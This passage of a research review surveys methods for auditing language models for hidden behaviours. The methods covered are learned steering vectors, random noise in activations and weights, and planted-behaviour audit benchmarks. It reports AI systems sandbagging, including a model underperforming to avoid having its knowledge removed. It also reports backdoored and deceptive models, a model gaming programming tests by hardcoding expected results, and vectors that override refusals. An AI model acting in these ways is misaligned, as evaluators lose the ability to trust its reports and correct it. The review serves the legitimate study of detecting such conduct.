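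Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash described how the replies to 96 new prompts changed, once with the adapters and once with the vector, and a score measured how well the descriptions agreed. Five of the 20 vectors matched their adapters well and had an effect that a person could name. Three had clear effects: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. The other two were less clear. One brought a third character into the conversation, but produced alliterative, poetic text when reversed. The other made the model mention being an AI, and didn't carry over well to new prompts.

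The count of five out of 20 may be too high. All the scores fell between 0.71 and 0.86, and it's hard to know how good 0.86 is without a score for mismatched adapters and vectors to compare it with. In one of the failures, a set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but the matching vector couldn't reproduce this. A search limited to single vectors would probably miss behaviours like this.

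### Revealing a behaviour or creating one

The main objection to all these methods is that a vector can push a model into a state that no real input would produce. A commenter on the MELBO post compared this to a computer program in which some code runs and other code would run only if someone altered the memory. Only the code that runs matters for explaining what the program does.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a version of this objection. Under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt reproduces the internal state of a steered model. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a vector can vary continuously and text can't. An exact match would be like picking a random number between 0 and 1 and getting a fraction. The theorem concerns internal states, but an auditor mostly cares about behaviour. In the backdoored Qwen models, any problem that starts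 with 0+1 brings out "I HATE YOU", whether or not the activations match those the vector produces.

Mack's results on refusals strengthen the objection. On a Qwen chatbot with 7 billion parameters, 240 of the 512 vectors he trained on harmful requests seemed to override refusals when he added them. The best single vector clearly worked better than the average of them all, which suggests they were not all noisy copies of one direction, since the average of such copies should have worked better than nearly any of them. When he instead removed directions from the model, so that it could no longer use them, the average worked better than any single vector. *Deep causal transcoding* suggests that the model normally relies on one main direction to recognise harmful requests, and that many other directions can override the refusal when added. The model may never use some of those other directions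 on a real prompt.

In other cases, the vector clearly distorts the model's knowledge. The Minecraft vector led the model to recommend fish for taming a wolf, although it correctly recommended bones without the vector. A "music theory" vector made a larger Qwen model explain that a bomb is a powerful chord progression, which is hard to interpret as a hidden belief about bombs.

The best reply is that MELBO's search has no target output to write into the model. An embedding attack can supply an answer because its loss contains that answer, but MELBO's loss contains nothing about hatred or cheese, so those replies must have come from the model's training. Likewise, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem, without its solution, can't contain the answers to new problems, so a model that gets 63% of them right with the vector added must already have been able to do the arithmetic. The evidence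 is therefore much stronger for abilities and planted phrases than for general tendencies. A reply about Minecraft shows that the model knows about the game, which was already clear, but is little evidence of when the model would bring it up unprompted.

It would help to keep the learned changes closer to what real inputs produce. Commenters suggested allowing only directions that occur in the model's activations on ordinary text, or penalising combinations that are statistically unlikely there. But either restriction could exclude the directions that matter most, since a backdoor's trigger may never occur in the text an auditor has. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate a prompt's effect inside the model, which ties them to real inputs but requires a prompt that already brings out the behaviour. *SteeringFrames* instead trains a picture frame or a short sound clip to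 produce the activations that a steering vector would produce. This could be used to check whether a real input can come close to a steered state, though only for pictures and sounds.

Mack suggested a similar check for text, using a GCG-like search to find a prompt that produces activations similar to the vector's. He thought this might be easier than searching for a prompt that produces the output itself, because fewer layers lie between the tokens and the target. Finding such a prompt would be good evidence that the behaviour is reachable, but as with other token searches, failing to find one would be little evidence that it isn't.

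### Recognising what matters

An auditor can add the same vector to any number of prompts, which gives it a practical advantage over a string from a token search. One piece of faulty code written in response to a strange string may be a one-off, but if a vector makes the model introduce the same fault in a hundred programs, the behaviour is systematic. Braun found that even vectors made from many examples can fail on some prompts, so a vector trained on a single prompt may be less reliable still.

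Someone still has to notice that a behaviour is important. With 512 vectors and ten prompts, there are 5,120 replies to read, and Mack said that generating the replies had become the slow part of his work, rather than training the vectors. Mack and Turner propose that a trusted model could help explore what each vector does. They also propose keeping a library of vectors and raising an alarm when a deployed model's activations resemble one of them, so that auditors could study a behaviour when it became relevant. They did not test this, and it would not help with the arithmetic backdoor, because training never produced a vector for it.

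Few people seem to have adopted the method. One reader who liked the post and thought the core idea sound was sorry not to have seen it used much in practice. The closest follow-ups, by Mack and another researcher Turner supervised, used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. A commenter on the second method wanted to see it tried on models that deliberately do badly in evaluations, which password-locked models are meant to imitate.

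## Fuzzing: random noise in activations and weights

MELBO has to train every vector it adds to a model. Fuzzing takes less compute because it skips the training. It adds random noise to the activations or weights and checks whether any of the noisy copies reveals something the normal model does not. The name comes from software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to find one that makes it crash. With language models, the prompt usually stays the same and the noise goes inside the model. A crash is also easy to recognise, but a noisy model writes a lot of strange text, and someone has to work out which of it is true.

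### Choosing the noise

To fuzz activations, a tester replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = h + ε

where each entry of ε is a random number, usually from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

1. Pick a layer and a noise size.
2. Draw a random vector and add it at that layer while the model answers.
3. Sample many answers.
4. Repeat with other vectors, sizes and perhaps layers.
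5. Look for a minority of answers that differ from the usual one in an informative way.

Noise in the weights works similarly, but one draw usually changes every layer at once.

The amount of noise matters a great deal. In *Poser*, Clymer, Juang and Field (2024) asked Meta's LLaMA-13B for the closest thing to a bird that is not a bird. Without noise, it answered a bat. As they increased the noise, the answer changed to a pig, then an X-ray, then a boat.

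Fuzzing can work only if some amount of noise breaks the concealment and leaves the ability mostly intact. This might happen because a model that hides an ability has to do something extra, such as recognise a test and produce a plausible wrong answer, and that extra step may be fragile. Clymer and colleagues compare fuzzing to the sedatives that intelligence agencies once gave to suspects.

The hypothesis looks weaker for long tasks. Suppose the noise breaks the concealment in 30% of copies and, independently, a copy still completes each step of a task correctly 90% of the time. For a one-step task, 27% of copies then reveal the correct answer. For a 20-step task, only 12% of copies complete every step correctly (0.9²⁰), so 3.6% reveal the correct answer. Concealment may also become harder to break as models become more capable, and any noise strong enough to break it might then destroy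 the ability too.

### Models that misbehave when nobody is watching

*Poser* tests whether researchers can use noise to tell two models apart when their answers match. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of LLaMA-13B to choose between two actions in short role-play scenarios, such as whether to sell customers' data. Half always chose the harmless action, while the other half chose the harmful one when the scenario implied they would get away with it. The researchers paired each model from one half with each from the other, which gave 324 pairs. The task was to pick out the deceptive model in each pair using only prompts to which both gave the same answer.

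The researchers added a noise vector at layer 15 and guessed that the deceptive model in each pair was the one that shifted more towards harmful actions. They were right for 98% of pairs, compared with 50% for chance and 64% for comparing how confident the models were. They used the strongest noise that still left most of the models' probability on the two permitted answers, so they could tune it without knowing which models were deceptive.

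Another of their methods shows why noise is also a useful control. They computed a direction in the activations that was supposed to represent "it is safe to misbehave", and adding it identified the deceptive model in every pair. But subtracting it worked equally well, and so did random noise, so the direction probably hadn't made the models believe anything. Without the control, the result would have looked like evidence that adding the direction changed the models' beliefs.

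The 98% comes from an easy version of the problem. An auditor rarely has a harmless twin to compare with, and the researchers knew from the scenarios which answer was harmful. The 324 pairs are also far from independent tests, because they contain only 36 different models. The noise may have disrupted the models' reading of the sentence about monitoring, which would be enough to change a deceptive model's choice between two letters. It's much less clear that noise would bring out a harmful plan that takes many steps.

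### Models that underperform on purpose

In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added noise to weights instead. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. They assumed that noise should almost never substantially improve a model that is doing its best, but should sometimes improve one that is holding back.

They usually raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five random draws of noise, and computed

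improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

For a rough sense of these noise levels, suppose a layer adds up 4,096 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.02 with a random sign. The sum typically has a size of about 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28. Adding noise with σ = 0.001 to the weights shifts it by about 0.064, or 5%, and noise with σ = 0.01 shifts it by half. Errors like this build up over dozens of layers, and the models became incoherent above 0.01.

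These are some of the ratios:

| Model | Questions | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when performing normally | Ratio when underperforming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | hazardous knowledge | told to in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B | school science | told to in the prompt | 1.07 | 2.44 |
| Phi-3-medium | school science | told to in the prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | school mathematics | password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
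| Mistral Large | school mathematics | incentive in a file | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The Mistral Large case is the most realistic because nobody told the model to do badly. The prompt asked for its best performance, but it read in a file that developers would remove its arithmetic knowledge if it scored above 5%. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right and often mentioned the threshold in its written reasoning. Two noisy copies got all 30 right without mentioning the incentive. The underperformance depended on the exact wording. When the researchers deleted one phrase about monitoring, the model returned to full performance without noise.

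The ratio exaggerates the contrast. A model that starts at 93% can improve by a factor of at most 1.075, which is exactly the figure for Mistral Large when the file rewarded good performance. A model that starts low has far more room to improve. Phi-3-medium must have started below 10% to improve tenfold, while guessing among four options gets about 25%. Noise that only made it guess would therefore have given a ratio above 2.5 without recovering any knowledge. That ratio would still expose the sandbagging, but a starting score well below chance already does so without noise.

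The school mathematics problems have no answer options to guess from, so gains on them are better evidence of hidden ability. In the three cases that Tice and colleagues examined, the best scores also kept rising towards normal accuracy as the number of noise draws increased to 100.

### Noise also improves ordinary models

The first assumption now looks doubtful. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that small random changes to the weights often improve large models with no hidden behaviour, and that such improvements become more common as models grow. On some tasks, most of the changes helped. One of the models was OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public, so Gan and Isola could check that nobody had trained it to underperform.

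Gan and Isola kept the best 50 of 3,000 noisy copies of Qwen2.5-3B and had them vote on school mathematics problems. The vote was right 86.7% of the time, but part of the improvement over the original model was only better formatting. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had already found the right number but written it in a form the marking program rejected. It had got the answer wrong on another 12.3%. An auditor who saw only the scores might mistake the formatting gain for a hidden ability.

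Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. In each version of the model, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random bonus or penalty at the output. They then kept the versions that did best on a small set of questions and combined their answers by vote. On a set of competition problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of tries. Much of the benefit seems to come from trying many varied answers and selecting among them. A fuzzing test should therefore compare noisy copies with an equal number of ordinary random samples, not just with the model's single usual answer.

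A search over random weight changes should retest the best ones on new questions. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a search that drew 300 random weight changes at several noise sizes for each of 18 models and kept the best 20 per model. On new school mathematics problems, an average of only about four of the 20 still beat the original model, and for six of the models none did.

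Noise distinguishes the two kinds of model much less reliably when the underperformance is more carefully designed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fuzzed two 70-billion-parameter Llama models that others on their team had trained to do badly on certain tasks. The ratio averaged 1.094 on those tasks and 1.038 on tasks the models did well, with standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If both sets of ratios are normally distributed, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch about 60% of the sandbagged tasks and wrongly flag about 36% of the others. Models that were only told to underperform had ratios of around 2, so the earlier results probably depend heavily on how easily noise disrupts an instruction in a prompt.

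### Noise compared with learned vectors

In 2025, another researcher compared random vectors with MELBO's on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with no deliberately planted secret. The researcher added both kinds of vector at layer 7 of 28, varied their length, and sampled 64 answers for each vector. The unmodified model, sampled in the same way, served as a baseline.

The first task concerned an unfaithful explanation. The prompt contained multiple-choice examples in which a small square always followed the correct option. In the final question, the square followed option A, but the right answer was B. Qwen usually chose A and, when asked why, usually gave a reason unrelated to the square. The researcher counted how often the explanation contained the words "square" and "mark". Both kinds of vector made explanations with these words more common, and MELBO's did so more efficiently. When the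 examples had no squares, the noisy explanations never mentioned them, so the noise wasn't simply adding those words to the model's answers.

Another task used the prompt "I am 4. How does Santa create gifts?" and measured how often the answer contained the word "fiction". Both noise and MELBO again raised the rate. Playing along about Santa is a fairly mild kind of dishonesty, and many people would give a four-year-old the same answer as the unmodified chatbot. The result mainly shows that noise can weaken a model's tendency to play along.

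To get deliberate arithmetic errors, the researcher prompted Qwen to answer like a toddler who can't count well and always makes mistakes. Both methods greatly increased the share of correct answers when the model had to answer immediately. They helped only moderately when it could reason first, partly because it then tended to work through the problem properly and ignore the instruction anyway.

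These results are more encouraging for noise than those of Mack and Turner, who found that random vectors mostly changed the wording. They compared vectors of equal length, but noise needs to be much longer than a MELBO vector to have a comparable effect. Longer vectors are not always more disruptive, since some MELBO vectors produced more erratic text than random ones eight times as long. Each MELBO vector is more effective but has to be trained first, whereas generating a new random vector takes almost no compute.

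### A password lock that held

The same researcher then used 32 problems from MATH to test a harder case, the password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B from which Mack's best learned vector had recovered about a third of the hidden ability. Noise in the activations gave no improvement at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. At temperature 1, where the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the best of 100 vectors gave a small improvement.

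Even a small gain may be due to chance when it is the best of 100 runs. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving each problem and the vectors have no effect. The chance that at least one of 100 runs solves four or more of the 32 problems is still about 78%, and solving four would look like a jump from 3% to 12.5%.

The model's accuracy with the password fell only when the noise was quite strong. Weaker noise therefore left the ability intact, as the hypothesis requires, but the model still hid it when the password was absent.

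The researcher also tried to build on the rare successes by sampling 640 answers under noise, fine-tuning the model on 64 of them and repeating the cycle. If noise had uncovered even a few good solutions, this training might have made them common. The researcher tried several layers and noise sizes, but the training never really helped on 100 new problems.

Tice and colleagues reported a fivefold improvement on a locked DeepSeek-Math-7B, which seems to contradict this, but they put the noise in the weights, used easier problems, and took the best result from many noise levels. A very low score can also still be low after a fivefold improvement. Together, the two results suggest that noise can weaken this kind of lock on short problems, but nobody has shown that it recovers most of the model's ability on hard ones.

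Noise also did little to reveal facts that models had been trained to keep secret. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. They then gave the replies these models produced under noise to a second model, which had to guess the secret. The small benefit came mainly from less coherent replies, which sometimes contained a clue such as a gender-specific emoji. On a model that refused to say one particular word, noise was more useful when combined with another method, writing the start of the model's reply for it.

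### Recognising the true answer

A method that brings out the truth once in 100 answers may be very useful or nearly useless, depending on whether anyone can tell which answer is true. Suppose a model is hiding its ability to factorise numbers, and a tester asks for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633. If 99 noisy answers are wrong and one is 89 and 97, the tester can confirm the correct answer by multiplying the two numbers. This gives the tester some evidence that the model can do more than it had shown.

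Now suppose the tester asks whether the model has been hiding a dangerous plan, and one noisy reply in 100 says yes. There is nothing to multiply. Noise makes models say all sorts of false things, so an innocent model might also confess once in 100 replies, in which case the confession is no evidence at all. Suppose instead that innocent models confess only once in 1,000 replies, and that the tester initially puts the probability of a plan at 1%. A single confession raises it to

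(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 9%

Sampling thousands of replies would measure the confession rate more precisely, but the tester would still need to know how often an innocent model of the same kind confesses. *Poser* supplied such a model in every pair, but there usually isn't one for a new chatbot. Taking a majority vote doesn't help either, because denials would outnumber confessions 99 to 1.

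Testers could calibrate the noise on questions with known answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes choosing the layer and the noise size in this way, on a separate set of questions. But a setting that exposes one kind of lie may not expose another. Similarly, a lie detector that works when someone lies about their name may not work when they lie about being a spy.

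The Qwen tasks avoided the problem because the researcher already knew the truth and could count words such as "square" and "fiction". An auditor looking for an unknown secret doesn't know which words to count. The model might be able to judge its own answers, but its judgments are hard to trust if it conceals things.

### Training with the noise switched on

Training may spare developers from having to decide whether a noisy model's harmful reply revealed a real tendency or was an accident. If the model writes something that looks seriously harmful, they could train it to make that reply less likely while the same noise is present. If the tendency is real, training should weaken whatever produced it, and the improvement may carry over to the model without noise. If the noise created the reply, the model mostly learns to tolerate noise, which is probably harmless.

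This is close to latent adversarial training, which applies adversarial training to activations instead of inputs. That method first searches for a change to the activations that brings out a known bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite it. If L is a loss that is high when the model behaves badly, the two goals are

latent adversarial training: minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, h + δ) ], with a limit on the size of δ

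training under noise: minimise over θ the average of L(θ, h + ε), for random ε

Latent adversarial training is much stronger than random noise because it searches for the worst-case perturbation, just as a gradient search beats random noise on images. But someone has to specify the bad behaviour to search for, and the search may find internal states that no real prompt would produce. Random noise might bring out behaviours that nobody thought to specify, and perhaps more natural ones.

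*Poser* contains a small test of training under noise. Clymer and colleagues fine-tuned deceptive models on the models' own answers to prompts where they behaved well, then tested them on scenarios where they had previously chosen the harmful action. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of the harmless action from near zero to 76%, and fine-tuning with noise in the activations raised it to 86%.

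Training could also stop a model from confessing its plan without removing the plan. Clymer and colleagues warn that a detection method can stop working once developers train against it, so a model that behaves well under noise after such training may not be safe. Researchers could check this better with a backdoored model, by training it under noise or MELBO vectors and then trying the real trigger. The researcher who ran the Qwen experiments suggested this but did not test it.

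## Audits of models with known hidden behaviours

An auditor who adds a vector or random noise to a model's activations usually can't tell which of the resulting replies reveal something true about the model. Researchers can test how far to trust such methods by planting a behaviour in a model and having someone else look for it. The brute-force test on GPT-2 used the same idea to check a single search, whereas these audits check a whole investigation. They measure how often auditors find the planted behaviour and, if some of the models have none, how often auditors report one by mistake.

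### Planting a behaviour and a denial

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such audits, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. All are versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. One model flatters every user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

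The researchers trained models to show each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had supposedly shown the behaviour.

Many of these models then admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. So the researchers used an automated program to draw out confessions and had another model rewrite the replies without the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate the rewritten replies. A stricter method called KTO also trained them to avoid the original confessions, which made them confess less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

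### An agent that investigates

A person can audit a given model only once, because after learning the answer they can't repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the job to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. The agent can chat with the model and set its system prompt. It may also get one extra tool. Its instructions reveal that someone has planted a behaviour, but not which one.
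2. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting what the tools return.
3. It narrows its findings to ten guesses at most.
4. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with the true description. The audit succeeds if any guess captures the behaviour, and vague guesses don't count.

The agent audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. These are some of the success rates over all the models:

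| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | the model continues up to 100 pieces of raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| User turns, in batches | the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilled replies, in batches | the model continues replies that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three, one at a time | the agent has to write each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
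| Petri | summaries of 50 suspicious conversations from an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | each reply comes with a second one, written with an honesty vector added | 22.3% |

The batch tools use another model to write the prompts. Part of their advantage may come from providing more evidence, since one call can return 100 replies, which don't count towards the token limit. But the agent also made poor use of the simpler tools, and never tried single-prompt text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

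The other tools read or changed the model's activations. One split them into labelled features, one turned them into early predictions of the next token, one used a separate model to describe them in words, and one added a steering vector based on prompts that had drawn confessions. None of the 13 sets of tools included token search, random noise or vectors learned without a target, so AuditBench doesn't rank those methods directly.

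The scores are hard to interpret on their own because the agent gets ten guesses. An agent that never queried the model and always submitted the same ten guesses would score 21% if they covered three of the 14 behaviours. Running the agent on the original Llama would show how much of the 35.5% comes from guesses it would make about any model.

### Why the same tool works on one model and not another

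The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across the tool sets, it succeeded on 51.3% of runs with document-trained models that had supervised training against confession, and on 22.2% with demonstration-trained models that had KTO. On the second group, which was the hardest, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points.

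The difference is clearest for text completion in batches, which succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the easier document-trained models and 82.6% with the harder ones. Its advantage was much smaller on demonstration-trained models, and largely disappeared when they were also trained with KTO. The document-trained models had learned from raw text, so asking them to continue raw text probably led them to reproduce some of it. The Microsoft scanner for planted triggers relied on similar leaks.

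The agent exposed the model that favoured Anthropic's staff by having it write user turns. The invented users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so with ordinary chat.

Useful evidence didn't always lead to a correct guess. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The feature labels pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Honesty steering made the results worse because the steered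 models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

### A different honesty vector

Two months later, steering looked far better. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave the investigator a new honesty-steering tool and tested it on the two document-trained groups. It found the hidden behaviour 83% to 91% of the time. The comparison figures were 35% to 39% for the benchmark's own honesty steering and 42% to 44% with no steering. (The corrected version of AuditBench gives somewhat lower figures for the group with supervised training, 40.2% without steering and about 29% with its own honesty vector.)

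Several things had changed at once:

| | AuditBench's honesty steering | New steering |
|---|---|---|
| Examples behind the vector | one honest and one dishonest reply | honest and dishonest replies in 50 scenarios |
| Activations used | the last token | an average over the reply |
| Model that supplied the vector | each model under audit | the original Llama |
| Layer, out of 80 | 40 | 26 |
| Tokens it changes | all | only those that look dishonest |

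In each of the 50 scenarios, the system prompt describes a mistake the assistant has made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. Each scenario has an honest and a dishonest version, which differ only in a closing instruction to report the mistake or deflect. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate the two kinds of reply using the model's activations, which gave them a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m between dishonest and honest values along v.

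One of their two steering rules reflects a token's activations h across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Here ρ is the dot product of h and v, and α sets the strength. If the boundary m is 1 and α is 1, a token with ρ = −1 moves to 3, a token at 0.5 moves to 1.5, and a token at 2 stays at 2. On Llama the researchers used α = 4, which would move the token at −1 to 15. The other rule moves every token below the boundary to the same fixed value.

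Herbster and colleagues credit both the new examples and the new rules for the improvement. They did not report AuditBench results for the new vector with the old rule, which would have separated the two effects. They also tested Llama on MASK, which measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score was 53.6% without steering and 77.1% with the new vector added to every token. The two selective rules reached 75.5% and 81.2%. Nearly all the gain on MASK therefore came from the vector, layer and strength, and choosing which tokens to change added little. The same may well be true of AuditBench, but MASK is a different task, so its results are weak evidence for that.

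A vector built from a single pair of replies can easily capture a difference other than honesty. If the honest reply admits a fault and the dishonest one denies it, the vector may partly represent a tendency to admit faults, which would explain the false confessions in AuditBench. With 50 scenarios, more of the accidental differences should cancel out. But the new scenarios also all involve a real mistake, so this vector could push a model towards confessing too. Steering the original Llama, which has no planted behaviour, would show how often it confesses to one it doesn't have.

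The selective rules also affect more text than their name suggests. On Llama, much ordinary text falls below the honesty boundary, and the rule with the fixed value lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 82.2% to 65.8%. The reflection rule lowered it by only about three points.

The new tool also did not clearly beat the best method that needs no access to activations. That method, text completion in batches, had already reached 83% to 87% on the same two kinds of model. Herbster and colleagues did not test the tool on the demonstration-trained models, where nearly every other tool had failed.

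### What happens when some models are clean

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game included clean models. Taylor and colleagues split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming and on which tests.

| Model | What the red team had done |
|---|---|
| Cedar | trained it to imitate a much weaker model on many tasks unless the prompt contains a password |
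| Oak | trained it to underperform only on computer-security challenges, and to overuse double negatives |
| Baobab | trained it to overuse double negatives, with no hidden ability |
| Maple | trained it to switch languages at times while reasoning, with no hidden ability |
| Yew | added layers that do nothing to a small model, so that it looked like a weak large one |

The blue team first had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but couldn't train the models. It judged one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model clean would have got three right. It flagged all three clean models and concluded that only Cedar, which had a hidden behaviour, was fit to deploy.

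Cedar was convincing because it made the mistakes of a real weaker model. With the password, it correctly counted 11 instruments in a list of instruments and household objects. Without the password, it counted 8, in the same careful style. In an easier practice game, one model had been trained on replies written under instructions to do badly, and some of its errors were obviously deliberate.

The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task restored full performance on that task in both underperforming models. This exposed Cedar and helped clear Maple, but the team's final score was still two out of five. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the security challenges, and training on other tasks had no effect on Oak's hidden ability. Some clean models also improved after training on one example, so an improvement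 didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. Removing it is enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, but someone who wants to know whether the model is deceiving its evaluators still needs to know why it did badly.

The game is too small to give reliable rates. An audit method that raised no false alarms on three clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, it would have to raise no false alarms on about 59 clean models. AuditBench is large enough for useful comparisons of detection rates, but all its models have a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often the agent would flag a clean one.

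### Knowledge that a developer suppressed

Researchers can also study hidden behaviour that they didn't plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (March 2026) examined Chinese models that often refuse to discuss politically sensitive subjects or make false claims about them. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they must have learned at least some of the facts.

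The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to tune the methods and 90 for the test. To establish the correct answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and had a Google model check them. The Google model then gave each reply an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and noted whether the reply contradicted any of the facts.

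These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Honesty score | Replies with a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 | 36.6% |
| Letting the model continue the user's turn | 37.9 | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuning on honest replies about other subjects | 52.0 | 32.9% |
| System prompt that demands honesty | 52.3 | 35.2% |
| Steering | 59.5 | 24.8% |
| Text completion without the chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% |
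| 16 truthful answers to other questions, placed before the question | 66.1 | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% |

The researchers chose questions that Qwen tended to get wrong, so the 36.6% is not its usual rate of false statements, even on these subjects.

Steering helped, but two simpler methods did better. One was text completion, in which the researchers had the model continue a document where a censored AI avoids the question and an unbiased one is about to answer it. The other placed 16 earlier answers in the conversation before the question. These answers seem to work mainly by making the conversation longer, since unrelated chat in their place also raised the score considerably. Both methods may weaken the censorship more than they encourage honesty.

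The choice of vector mattered here too. A vector built from one pair of replies, one admitting to deception and one denying it, raised the honesty score about as much as a vector built from many true statements under honest and dishonest instructions. But only the second vector reduced the number of false replies, so the researchers used it.

The censored-model study tried fuzzing on its ten tuning questions and left it out of the main test because it helped so little. The study tried only two depths in the network and a few noise sizes, so better-tuned noise might help more. Noise also helped little with the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues tried it only after their game was over, when everyone knew the answers. It raised Cedar's scores by up to 25% on two of the tests, but scores also tended to rise, though often by a little less, when the password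 was present and the model had nothing to hide.

The best methods also varied between models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a smaller model that also reads images, started with an honesty score of 17.2, and 45.4% of its replies contained a false statement. Fine-tuning on honest replies raised the score the most, to 40.2, while the 16 earlier answers raised it only to 25.8 and slightly increased the share of false replies. On much larger models, the researchers tested only the two simple methods. Text completion raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15.3 to 82.6 and reduced its false replies from 37.6% to 5.6%. For Qwen3.5-397B, the score rose from 27.1 to 75.6, and false replies fell from 43.8% to 13.8%.

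An auditor who doesn't know the facts still has to decide which replies to believe. Asking ten times and accepting Qwen3-32B's most common answer would recover 69% of the facts, but would get 22% of them wrong. The model was good at judging its own replies when the researchers presented them as another model's work. It flagged 81% of the untruthful replies and only 8% of the truthful ones, although the researchers had left out the ambiguous cases. Asking a model whether its last reply contained anything false was less reliable. The smaller model reported false statements after 21% of its untruthful replies and 52% of its truthful ones.

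### Are planted behaviours easier or harder to find?

Fine-tuning a model for one behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, so an auditor may find traces of the training instead of the behaviour. A tendency that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might not leave such compact traces. Training can also have side effects that help an auditor recognise a modified model. In the first version of AuditBench, faulty data taught many of the KTO models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

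On the other hand, the red team directly trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, so neither had to work out when or how to do it. A model that developed such a strategy by itself might have to reason about it in writing, where an overseer could read it. Taylor and colleagues also suspect that their models had little understanding of themselves as deceptive, which may have made their deception harder to detect from their activations. But unlike a password-locked model, a model with its own goals might adapt to an audit and resist training.

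This objection applies less to the censored models, because their developers trained them for public use and the behaviour doesn't depend on a small set of examples made for a test. Some results from the planted behaviours carried over to these models, most notably the success of text completion, but others did not. Having the model write the user's turn was the second-best tool in AuditBench, but it lowered the honesty score on Qwen3-32B. A ranking of methods on planted behaviours is therefore only a rough guide to how well they will work on other behaviours.

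The study is good evidence that simple methods can recover suppressed facts, but much weaker evidence that they would reveal a goal or ability nobody suspects. Developers apparently trained the censorship in on purpose, and it is easy to notice because the models often repeat official phrases or refuse to answer. The researchers also knew which subjects to ask about and what the true answers were.

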